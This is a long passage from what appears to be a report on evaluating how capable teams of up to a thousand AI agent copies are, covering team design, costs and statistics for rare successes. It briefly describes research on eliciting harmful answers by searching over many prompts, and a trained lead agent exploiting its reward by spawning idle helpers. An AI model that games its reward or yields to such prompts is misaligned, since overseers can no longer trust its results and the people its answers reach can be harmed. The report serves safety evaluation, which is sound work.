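The model can also decide how to organise its copies while they work. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), a lead agent directs coding agents on open-ended problems and chooses which partial solutions they should develop. With a budget of $50 per task, this system beat CORAL, an existing multi-agent system, on 10 of 15 tasks and tied on 2.

Having one copy lead the others only works if the model is good at leading. In a simplified version of the experiment, the lead only had to decide which solution to extend next. MiniMax-M2.5 struggled even with that, so the researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.6 in charge of MiniMax helpers.

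*SwarmBench* measured how much the lead matters by having ten models direct the same pool of helpers on eight kinds of task. The lead couldn't use tools or answer questions itself. Average scores ranged from 25 with Qwen3-30b-a3b as lead to 50 with GPT-5.4. The leads were better at dividing and assigning work than at combining the results. Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. Giving leads notes on what had worked in earlier runs improved performance on several tasks, so any serious elicitation effort should include a few practice runs.

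If a self-organised team fails, the evaluator should find out whether the lead was at fault. One way is to repeat the trial with a stronger model as lead, at least if the attacker in the safety case could get one.

### Models trained to direct helpers

Some developers now train this skill directly. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did so with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Training changes only the lead, which can create helpers and give them work. The helpers run on a fixed earlier version of the model, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which of many agents made the mistake. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) also trains only the lead.

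The reward in Moonshot's method has three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The main part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, depends on the quality of the final result. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating helpers, because without it the lead tends to do everything itself. But a lead can exploit that reward by creating many helpers with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that helpers complete. Moonshot gradually reduces the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so that by the end only the result counts.

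The training also limits the number of steps on the critical path, the slowest chain of steps. Each stage adds the lead's steps and those of its slowest helper. Suppose the lead takes one step and its three helpers take 10, 10 and 40. The stage then counts as 41 steps. If the lead splits the same work evenly, each helper takes 20 steps and the stage counts as 21.

| Test | One copy of Kimi K2.5 | Trained lead with helpers |
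|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard questions that need web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts from the web) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own tests | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the team also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, the team's gain shrinks from 17.8 points to 3.5 when the single copy discards old material as its context fills up, which lets it score 74.9%. The largest remaining gain is on Moonshot's own tests, with tasks the company designed to reward parallel work. These comparisons don't match the arms by tokens. They also don't include an untrained lead, so they can't show how much the training added.

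For the next version, K2.6, Apidog, a software company, lists Moonshot's BrowseComp scores as 83.2% for one agent and 86.3% for the swarm.

The maximum swarm size grew from 100 helpers and 1,500 steps in K2.5 to 300 helpers and 4,000 steps in K2.6. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, treats the K2.6 figures as limits of the product, not as evidence that Moonshot trained with teams that large. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for the newer K3 Swarm, gives the same limits. If all 300 helpers take part, they have only about 13 steps each on average, so these teams are suited to large numbers of short tasks. Kimi's launch post listed direct messages between helpers as a future addition.

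### Why an old design may be a poor test

A hand-built organisation usually compensates for particular weaknesses of the model it was designed for. It may have a separate checker because the lead missed errors, or fixed roles because the model divided work badly. Anthropic notes that stronger leads, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly judge their helpers' work without a separate checker. For such a model, the checker may mostly add messages and delay.

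The mismatch can be worse for a model trained to direct helpers, because it has learned to decide when to divide a task, how many helpers to create and what to tell them. If the harness fixes the team at five agents with set roles, the model can't use that skill. It may then do no better than a predecessor without this training, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the training added no dangerous capabilities. An evaluator should therefore include the organisation the model was trained with, using the developer's own tools and message formats where possible.

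However, that organisation shouldn't be the only one tested. A lead trained to send out short web searches may be poor at running a project where helpers need to exchange findings for days. Training that limits the critical path may also make a lead stop when an attacker with a large budget would carry on. Keeping one older design in every trial also lets evaluators compare new models with their predecessors.

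### A search in stages

A sensible approach is to test many designs with small teams and only a few with large ones. The numbers below are an example. A copy-run is one copy working on one task for its full budget.

| Stage | Designs | Copies per team | Runs per design | Copy-runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 24 | 10 | 4 | 960 |
| Second round | 6 | 100 | 2 | 1,200 |
| Final, on reserved tasks | 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 4,000 |

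This takes 6,160 copy-runs. Testing all 24 designs twice with a thousand copies would take 48,000.

1. **Set the rules before the first run.** The evaluator fixes the total budget, the tasks for each stage and the rule for promoting designs, and puts aside some tasks that no designer or search program may see.
2. **Screen designs that really differ.** In Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment, prompts that told agents how to organise made little difference, so it isn't enough to vary the wording. The designs should differ in who assigns work, who can read what, how the team stores its results and who checks them. At least one should come from the model itself.
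3. **Improve the promoted designs.** The records of failed runs show whether helpers were idle, repeated one another's work or never saw a crucial result. The evaluator can fix these faults and adjust each design's prompts separately before the next round.
4. **Freeze the finalists and run them on the reserved tasks.** Further changes at this point would turn the reserved tasks into more practice.

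The reserved tasks are necessary because the top score in a large search is partly due to luck. Suppose all 24 designs are equally good and solve 30% of tasks in the long run. If the evaluator scores each one on a separate set of 20 tasks, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and the best of the 24 will typically score about 50%. On new tasks, that design will score around 30%. The design chosen by Song and colleagues passed 70% of the development tasks and 66% of the test tasks, although chance could explain a gap that small.

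An attacker with a single target, however, doesn't need a design that works on new tasks, and can keep changing how the copies are organised until they succeed on that target. The evaluator should therefore report the best score from the search as well as the score on reserved tasks. The score on reserved tasks estimates how well the design works in general. The best score from the search gives some idea of what tailoring the design to one job can achieve, though luck inflates it.

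The report should also state how many designs the evaluator tried, including any that crashed. Failure after two designs is weak evidence that the model can't do the task, and failure after 200 varied designs is much better evidence. If a team succeeds, the number of designs tried shows how much effort an attacker might need to find one that works.

### Why the best team of ten may not be the best team of a thousand

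A weakness of this procedure is that it drops most designs after testing them with only ten copies, and some problems hardly exist at that size. If a lead takes a minute to write each assignment, ten helpers all have work after ten minutes, but the last of 999 helpers waits more than 16 hours.

Screening designs in small trials can also reject one that would have done well at a larger scale. Ten agents may spend more time updating a database than it saves them, while a thousand could hardly work without one. Deputies make no sense in a team of ten. Small trials may also never use the parts of a design that matter most in large ones. *SPD-RAG* can merge its helpers' reports in several layers when there are too many to read at once, but Akay and colleagues never needed the layers in their experiments, because each question had only about 11 documents and the reports always fitted into one batch.

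The evaluator can hedge against this in several ways. They can promote the best design of each form, instead of the best six overall, so that one bad round doesn't eliminate every team with a shared database. They can also reserve a place in the second round for a design made for large numbers of copies, such as a lead with deputies, whatever it scores with ten. The final should also include a hundred separate teams of ten, all using the best ten-copy design, which avoids the problem of size if a verifier can pick out the best result.

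Evaluators can also test some parts at full size without running a full team. They can test whether a lead agent can handle 999 helpers by sending it 999 stored reports from earlier runs, with a few important findings hidden among them, and checking whether it acts on those findings. They can test a shared database in a similar way, using a simple program that writes to it as often as a thousand agents would. If the ranking of two designs reverses between ten copies and a hundred, both should be included in the final round of testing, because the ranking may reverse again.

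## What does a trial with a thousand copies cost?

Every design in the final round needs several runs with a thousand copies. At November 2026 list prices, a run like the 1,000-agent Fermat proof would cost roughly $130,000 to $310,000, mostly for the tokens the model reads and writes. The evaluator also has to pay for engineering, grading and repeat runs.

### An estimate from the 1,000-agent Fermat run

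The agents wrote about 2 billion output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens, so this output cost about $80,000, or about $80 per agent. The same output would have cost about $100,000 at the price of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, so an evaluator should check current prices before relying on any figure here.

Input tokens add to the cost. Carlini's 16 agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million while building their compiler, a ratio of about 14 to 1. If the Fermat agents read in the same proportion, they would have read about 29 billion tokens, which would cost about $230,000 at the full input price of $8 per million. Their actual ratio may differ, since a proof may need more or less reading than a compiler.

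Agents read so much because the model processes the whole context again at every step. If each of $k$ steps adds $d$ tokens and the harness removes nothing, the model reads

$$d\,(0+1+\dots+(k-1))=\frac{d\,k(k-1)}{2}$$

tokens of earlier material. With 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the context ends up at only 100,000 tokens, but the model has read almost 5 million. *Proof of Time*, a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, shows the effect in practice: when *Proof of Time* (2026) raised the limit on an agent's messages from 15 to 30 or 50, token use often grew faster than the limit. Harnesses keep this growth in check by replacing old material with a summary. The one that McFadyen and colleagues used did so whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens.

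Most of this reading repeats text the model has just processed, and developers charge much less for it if the user stores it in a cache. Fable 5.2 reads cached text for $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the full price. Suiche's *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II* describes a project in which Fable 5 wrote about 407,000 tokens and read 27.5 million from the cache, with only 11,000 tokens of fresh input. At the same ratio of cached reading to writing, the Fermat agents would have read 135 billion cached tokens for about $27,000. Storing text costs $10 per million tokens, so storing everything the agents wrote would add another $20,000. At that price, the text stays in the cache for only five minutes. If an agent waits longer than that for Lean to check a proof, the user has to pay to store the text again or use one-hour storage at $16 per million tokens.

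The agents' workspaces cost little by comparison. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours need 28,700 hours of machine time, which would cost about $2,300 at the $0.08 per hour Anthropic charges to run an agent on its hosting service.

| | Mostly cached input | No caching |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Input tokens | $47,000 | $229,000 |
| Workspaces | $2,300 | $2,300 |
| Total for one run | About $129,000 | About $311,000 |

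The right-hand column could be closer to the truth, even though it may look like a worst case. Carlini's run cost about $9 for every million tokens he counted. That rate is too high if most of those tokens were cheap cache reads, so his count probably excludes cache reads. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens drive the cost of coding agents even with caching, and that token use varies widely from run to run. A short pilot on the actual task will give a better estimate than either ratio.

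Workspaces become expensive when the agents need more than an ordinary machine. For AI research, METR (2026) proposes counting the cost of tokens, experiments and human labour together. Giving each of the thousand agents one graphics processor for its experiments, at an assumed $3 an hour, would add $86,000 to the cost of the run.

### Engineers and graders

Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. For example, when the agents started compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so the extra agents added nothing. Carlini then wrote a harness that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the new one. If the kernel failed, the fault was in those files, and each agent could work on a different set.

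With a thousand agents, a flaw like this could waste nearly the whole token bill, so it makes sense to spend heavily on engineering before the first large run. Three engineers for four months, at an assumed $20,000 a month each, would cost $240,000, about as much as one or two large runs. Later trials can reuse much of what they build.

The cost of grading depends almost entirely on the task. A program can cheaply check a Lean proof or run a set of tests, but producing something a program can check may take longer. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents found the solution after about 88 hours and that another model needed 17 more hours to write and verify it in Lean.

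Human grading can cost more than the run. Anthropic's 45-agent search produced 266 vulnerabilities, about six per agent. At that rate, a thousand agents would report around 5,900. If an expert needed two hours to check each one, at $100 an hour, checking them all would cost about $1.2 million. The rate would probably fall as the easy flaws ran out. Experts could also check only a random sample, but the evaluator would then have only an estimate of how many findings are real.

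### The cost of a full design

Suppose an evaluator compares teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies, with three ways of organising them and five runs of each combination. At $80 of output per copy, the runs would cost about $1.33 million.

| Copies per team | Runs | Copy-runs | Cost of output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | $1,200 |
| 10 | 15 | 150 | $12,000 |
| 100 | 15 | 1,500 | $120,000 |
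| 1,000 | 15 | 15,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Total | 60 | 16,665 | $1,333,200 |

Nine-tenths of the money goes on the largest teams. With input tokens and workspaces, the total rises to between $2.2 million and $5.2 million. (A single copy has nothing to organise, so five runs at that size would be enough, but this saves only $800.)

That pays for one model on one task. The evaluator also needs a long run to match the compute of the largest teams, with one copy getting a thousand copies' worth of output tokens. Each long run would add $80,000, so five would add $400,000.

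Crashes raise the cost. If half of all attempts failed halfway through and had to restart, the evaluator would pay for 50% more tokens. The evaluator also has to pay to find good organisations before comparing them. The staged search with 6,160 copy-runs would cost about $493,000 in output tokens, compared with $3.84 million for testing all 24 designs twice at full size.

In its fantasy-game experiment, Anthropic tested teams of 10 to 80 agents with five models and three prompts, for 12 hours each. Running the 80-agent team once with each combination of model and prompt takes 14,400 agent-hours, about half as many as the single 1,000-agent Fermat run.

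### How many tokens does a task need?

The estimates so far assume that $80 of output per copy is enough. For a different task, an evaluator can start from a relation that AISI found between the time a task takes a skilled person and the tokens an agent needs to solve it. It comes from 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. If $h$ is the human time in hours and $T_1$ the number of tokens for a one-hour task, then

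$$T(h)=T_1h^{b},\qquad b\approx 0.7\text{ to }1.0.$$

AISI gives examples of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. These rise faster than the formula allows. With $b=1$, an hour's work should take 60 times as many tokens as a minute's, but even the step from 9,000 to a million is a factor of 111. The examples are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

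The difference matters for long tasks. Extending the formula from The Last Ones (about 20 hours and at least 30 million tokens) gives about 50 to 60 million tokens for a 40-hour task and 0.75 to 3 billion for a 2,000-hour task. If week-long work takes billions of tokens, the 2,000-hour task could take a hundred billion or more. An evaluator who sets the token budget by the formula alone may stop a team long before it has had a fair chance to complete the task.

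The exponent also affects what it costs to split a job. Dividing $h$ hours of work into $n$ equal parts changes the number of tokens by a factor of

$$\frac{n\,T(h/n)}{T(h)}=n^{1-b}.$$

For a thousand parts, this is 1 if $b=1$ and about 8 if $b=0.7$, not counting any messages between copies. If the true exponent is above 1, as AISI's examples suggest, splitting the job saves tokens. AISI warns that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. It also measured only single agents, so nobody knows whether the relation holds for parts of a job divided among a team.

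It is still a useful check on the budget per copy. At Carlini's ratio of input to output tokens, each Fermat agent had about 2 million output tokens and 29 million input tokens, roughly what The Last Ones required. On AISI's trend, that is enough for each copy to do work that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. If an evaluator gave each copy only a million tokens in total, most copies would run out before finishing an hour-long part.

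As budgets grow, each extra dollar brings a smaller gain. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If a doubling adds 3 percentage points, a gain of 15 points takes five doublings, so an $80,000 budget would have to grow 32-fold, to $2.56 million.

One way to decide where to stop is to look at the cost per success. If an attempt costs $C$ on average and succeeds with probability $R$, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of one success as

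$$v=\frac{C}{R}.$$

If each copy costs $80 to run and one in a thousand succeeds, each success costs $80,000. The cost per success is high when the token budget is very small, because almost no copies succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success.

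Cost per success helps an evaluator choose a budget for tasks the model sometimes solves. If the model never succeeds, the cost per success is infinite at every budget, so the evaluator can't use it to decide how much is enough. The evaluator then has to base the limit on what the attacker in the safety case could spend. Erol and colleagues found that voting among several answers was rarely worth its cost, but an attacker who needs a single success may pay for it anyway.

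Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons why runs may cost more. The tasks may be larger, or the model's compute may cost more relative to paying a person to do the same task. A $300,000 run is cheap for work that would take a group of experts years, but expensive for a week's work. Evaluators should therefore report the estimated human cost of the task next to the cost of the run.

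### Ways to save, and what each gives up

The largest teams account for most of the cost, so cutting their runs saves the most. Giving them two runs per organisation instead of five reduces the cost of output tokens for the full design from $1.33 million to $613,000. But two runs give little information about how much results vary, and a team that succeeds 30% of the time would fail both about half the time.

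**Stopping early** can save money with little loss if the evaluator stops only attempts or agents that are stuck. McFadyen and colleagues used a second model to end any attempt that had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. A similar rule could shut down stuck agents while the rest of the team continues.

Stopping the whole team is riskier, and how risky depends on the task. On the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points. The August Fermat team would have failed if stopped on the tenth day. Evaluators should set any rule for stopping a team before the trial and count a stopped run as unfinished in the report.

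**Cheaper helper models** reduce the cost of output. With Fable 5.2 as the lead and 999 helpers running Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2 million output tokens per agent would cost about $20,000 instead of $80,000. With Claude Opus 5.5 helpers, the output would cost $40,000, but cached text costs the same as with Fable 5.2, so the saving on the whole run is less than half. Weaker helpers may also need more tokens for the same work. Most importantly, if the mixed team fails, a thousand copies of the stronger model might still succeed. Mixed teams are therefore better for comparing organisations than for the final trial.

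**Partial credit** gets more information from each run. AISI divides The Last Ones into 32 milestones, so a team that gets most of the way scores higher than one that fails at the start. But later milestones go untested once a team gets stuck, and reaching 25 of the 32 doesn't show how likely the team is to reach the last. The milestones in one run also depend on one another, so scoring them can't replace repeat runs.

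Evaluators can also cut the cost of the tests that agents run as they work. Carlini's harness had an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests, with a different sample for each agent, so the team still covered all of them. Rare faults may take longer to find this way. Anthropic halves its token prices for requests submitted in batches, which suits grading that can wait. The agents can make little use of this discount because each needs the answer to one request before it can make the next.

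Short runs can sometimes replace long ones when the aim is to compare models. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could tell successive model generations apart from 20 runs cut off at a million tokens. The full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could solve, and an inability argument depends on that prediction.

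### Who could run such a trial?

Developers can clearly afford such a safety trial, since OpenAI ran a larger effort on mathematics within a week. Its agents wrote about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they tried in the Navier–Stokes effort, nine times as many as the full design needs. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the solution. On his weblog, Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used an internal model whose running costs are unknown, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

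AISI has an unusually large budget for a public institute. Its parent department, DSIT, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year (about $78 million at $1.30 to the pound) after that until 2029/30. The full design would cost $2.2 million to $5.2 million for one model on one task, or 3% to 7% of the planned annual budget. Ten tasks would take between a quarter and two-thirds of that budget, which also covers staff and all other research.

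AISI's usual tests are far cheaper. In its cyber evaluations with a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 107 tasks would cost about $5,400. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which it could use to run large teams of open-weight models. It can't run a closed model there unless the developer provides the weights.

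Academic groups and non-profits usually work on a much smaller scale. *Proof of Time* cost $11,364 to develop, less than a tenth of the cost of one large run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) used only 14 problems because of its compute budget, with five sessions per problem and 100 million tokens per session. The total was 7 billion tokens per AI system, including cached input, and a single run with a thousand copies could use several times as many. Groups like these could afford to test teams of ten copies and perhaps a few teams of a hundred.

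A developer can remove this obstacle by paying for the tokens. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* describes a three-person team that ran 100 agents for 30 days, with OpenAI covering the bill. The $1.3 million is almost exactly the price of the full design's output tokens. The same work would have cost about $300,000 without the faster, more expensive mode, so a trial should use such a mode only if clock time matters to the safety case.

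Outside evaluators need more than money to test dangerous capabilities. Anthropic limits how much ordinary customers can use its models at once, so running a thousand agents may require a special arrangement. *Claude Fable 5.2* also explains that safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. An evaluator who bought ordinary access could spend millions of dollars and partly measure the wrong model, so they would need approved access to a version without those safeguards.

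A shared trial is probably the most practical arrangement. The developer provides the model, the machines and the tokens, which cost it less than the list price, and a public institute chooses the tasks and sets the rules. Several institutes could also divide the tasks among themselves. AISI and Irregular, a security company, have already done this on a small scale, each testing models on its own private cyber tasks.

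A shared trial is somewhat less independent. The developer will see the tasks when they run on its machines and could train later models on them, so the institute needs new tasks for each trial. The developer also knows best how to organise copies of its model, but it has little reason to make a dangerous result more likely. The institute should therefore be able to change the prompts and the way the copies are organised, order extra runs, and read the complete logs.

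## Can small teams predict what a thousand copies would do?

A run with ten copies costs about a hundredth as much as a run with a thousand, so evaluators could save a lot of money by testing small teams and extrapolating to large ones. Extrapolation works in principle for independent copies, but it takes far more small runs than one might expect. It is much less reliable for coordinated teams, because some of the problems that determine how a large team performs barely appear in a small one.

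### How many failures does it take to rule out a success?

If a copy succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, at least one of a thousand independent copies succeeds about 63% of the time. But nobody knows $p$ in advance. An evaluator who has seen $n$ failures and no successes can only work out how large $p$ could be without making those failures surprising. At 95% confidence, the largest such value satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large. The highest success rate that $N$ copies could still have is then

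$$1-0.05^{N/n}.$$

| Failed single runs | Highest $p$ still possible | Highest success rate still possible for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 26% |
| 58,400 | 0.0051% | 5% |

Even after a thousand failures in a row, a group of a thousand copies might still nearly always succeed. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports an experiment with no successes in 256 trials, although the exact probability of success was 1 in 70. At that probability, 256 trials all fail about 2.5% of the time. A thousand trials would almost certainly have included a success. Resampling the observed results, a common way to estimate uncertainty, could not have revealed that success was possible, because it never generates an event that is missing from the data.

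Suppose a safety case needs 95% confidence that a thousand copies succeed at most 5% of the time. The evaluator could show this with 59 trials of a thousand copies each, if every trial failed, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. About 58,400 runs of single copies would also be enough, if every run failed. The first option takes 59,000 copy-runs, so at $80 of output tokens per copy, either would cost about $4.7 million.

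However, the two options rest on different assumptions. The 59 large trials only have to be independent of one another, and the copies within a trial can influence each other in any way. The 58,400 single runs support the same conclusion only if the attempts are independent and a copy in a large trial is no more likely to succeed than a copy tested alone.

### Unequal tasks and correlated attempts

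The formula applies to one task with a fixed $p$, and it gives badly wrong predictions when evaluators apply it to the average score on a set of tasks. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each. If every problem had the same $p$ of 0.0002, Gemma-2B would have solved 86% of them with 10,000 attempts each, but it solved only 7.1%.

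The extra attempts still made a large difference. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. But Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, and choosing the right attempt was much harder for mathematical word problems, where no program checked the answers. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of these problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share that the best selection method got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

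Brown and colleagues described the rising scores with a simple curve, $c \approx \exp(ak^b)$, where $c$ is the share of problems solved, $k$ is the number of attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve fitted many of their results but not all. Some models solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why progress on a whole set is much slower than on one problem. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 cuts the chance of failure from 37% to less than 0.01%. But a set usually contains some problems with a far smaller $p$, and these remain unsolved long after the others are solved. If the density of problems near $p=0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, then for a large number of attempts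 $k$, the unsolved share falls roughly as $k^{-b}$. With $b = 0.3$, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share.

The pattern depends on the model. When researchers tried to get Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests, they succeeded on every request within their budget, and the curve rose faster than any power law because none of the requests was very hard. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve more tasks and, on all but one of their benchmarks, solve them more consistently. This leaves fewer tasks that a model fails at first but solves with more attempts, so a curve fitted to an older model may overstate how much extra attempts help its successor.

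Correlation between copies has a similar effect. Suppose that in one trial out of 100, the shared instructions suggest a workable approach, and every copy then has a 10% chance of success. In the other 99 trials, no copy can succeed. The average $p$ is still 0.001, but a thousand copies succeed in about 1% of trials rather than 63%. Some correlation is likely because copies of one model often behave alike.

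The lower success rate isn't reassuring, because it follows only if we know the average $p$, and correlation also makes $p$ harder to estimate. If an evaluator runs 58,400 copies with the same instructions and all of them fail, the instructions may have caused the failures. The runs are then closer to one observation than to 58,400. An attacker who writes better instructions, or gives different copies different ones, may succeed quickly.

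### Forecasting rare successes

Since 2025, several groups have looked for ways to estimate small probabilities with fewer runs. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) forecasts success on a whole set of problems from a small number of attempts. The usual method, drawing a straight line through the early results on logarithmic scales, works poorly because the easier problems shape the early part of the curve and the hardest ones shape the rest. In the paper's tests, such lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

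Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how $p$ varies across the problems. They assume it follows a beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and choose the parameters that best fit the number of successes on each problem. They also make most of their attempts on the problems that seem hardest, since these matter most for the forecast. They tested the method on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, and its forecasts were more accurate than those of the earlier methods.

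The same model can give a rough forecast for a task that has failed every time. If a task has failed $n$ times, the probability that $N$ more independent copies succeed at least once is approximately

$$1-\left(\frac{\beta+n}{\beta+n+N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, there is still a 38% chance that at least one of the next thousand copies solves a task after 100 failures, and a 13% chance after 1,000 failures. These figures are much lower than the upper limits in the table above because the method uses information from the other tasks in the set. They are less reliable for a dangerous task if it doesn't resemble those other tasks. The method also assumes that $p$ is never exactly zero, so it can't identify a task the AI model will never solve.

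*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting whether any of a large number of prompts will get a model to reveal how to make a dangerous substance. The method estimates each prompt's probability of success, even if it is one in a million, which provides more information than a record of the model refusing. It then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger collection of prompts. In tests that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

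Predictions within a factor of ten are useful for deciding where to look, but that margin is wide for a safety case. Across all the sizes Jones and colleagues tried, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and underestimates are the dangerous errors. The method is also hard to apply to agents. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of a short, fixed text directly from the model, but an agent that works for a day can succeed in countless ways, and the evaluator usually learns only whether it succeeded.

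*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to give harmful answers that it seldom gives. The method alters the model to make these answers more common, then corrects the estimate for the alteration. It can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. There is no equally simple way to alter a model so that it carries out a long attack more often but by the same means as the original.

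### When failed attempts leave something behind

Another way to deal with rare successes is to divide a long task into milestones and start a copy just before each one. Copies may reach individual milestones often enough to measure, even if they complete the whole task too rarely to observe. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what a series of failures in such a test proves about a longer campaign. The answer depends on whether a failed attempt destroys earlier progress.

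Suppose a task has $k$ milestones, each attempt at a milestone succeeds with a small probability $p$, and the campaign allows $B$ attempts in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the probability of finishing is about $Bp^k$. If the agent keeps each milestone it has reached, the probability is about $(Bp)^k/k!$, as long as $Bp$ is small.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a 2024 evaluation in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If failures erase all progress, the answer is at least 169 attempts, or 185 using a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the answer is only 10.

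Independent copies each start from the beginning, but a team with a shared code repository can keep every milestone that any member reaches. With four milestones and $p = 0.01$, a thousand attempts finish the task in about one in 100,000 campaigns if every failure erases the progress, and in about 99% of campaigns if equally skilled copies save their progress. An evaluator who tests independent copies and applies the result to a team with shared storage could underestimate the team's chance of success by a factor of about 100,000.

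The calculation assumes that the milestones must come in order, that no other route leads to the goal, and that a copy placed just before a milestone is at least as likely to reach it as one that got there by itself. Tests of the separate milestones can't confirm any of these assumptions. The bound also fails if two milestones depend on the same hidden condition. If that condition holds with probability $r$, the agent may pass both milestones with probability $r$ instead of $r^2$.

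### Why ten copies can't reveal the limits of a thousand

Members of a team can also get in one another's way. Engineers have studied a similar problem in computer systems, where adding processors or users eventually stops increasing the amount of work done. Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, describe it with the Universal Scalability Law. If one processor does one unit of work in a given time, $N$ processors do

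$$C(N)=\frac{N}{1+\sigma(N-1)+\kappa N(N-1)}$$

units in the same time. The coefficient $\sigma$ measures the effect of queueing for something that only one can use at once. In a team of agents, this could be a lead who hands out assignments. The coefficient $\kappa$ measures the cost of keeping everyone's information consistent, for example when agents have to read one another's changes before making their own. This cost grows with the number of pairs, so it can be tiny in a small team and overwhelming in a large one.

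Suppose two teams both have $\sigma = 0.02$ but differ in $\kappa$. The table gives their output as a multiple of what one copy produces.

| Copies | $\kappa = 0.0001$ | $\kappa = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 32 |

The two teams perform almost identically with ten copies each, but with a thousand, the second does four times as much work as the first. The first team does slightly less with a thousand copies than it did with ten. Output peaks at $N=\sqrt{(1-\sigma)/\kappa}$, which is about 99 copies for the first team and 313 for the second.

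Small trials can't separate the two. The denominator equals $1+(N-1)(\sigma+\kappa N)$, so a trial with $N$ copies measures only the sum $\sigma+\kappa N$. At ten copies, this sum is 0.021 for one team and 0.0201 for the other. If results vary by 20% from run to run, telling these teams apart would take roughly 3,500 runs with ten copies, even if the evaluator already knew $\sigma$. That is 35,000 copy-runs, the same number as in 35 trials with a thousand copies. With a hundred copies per team, a handful of runs would be enough.

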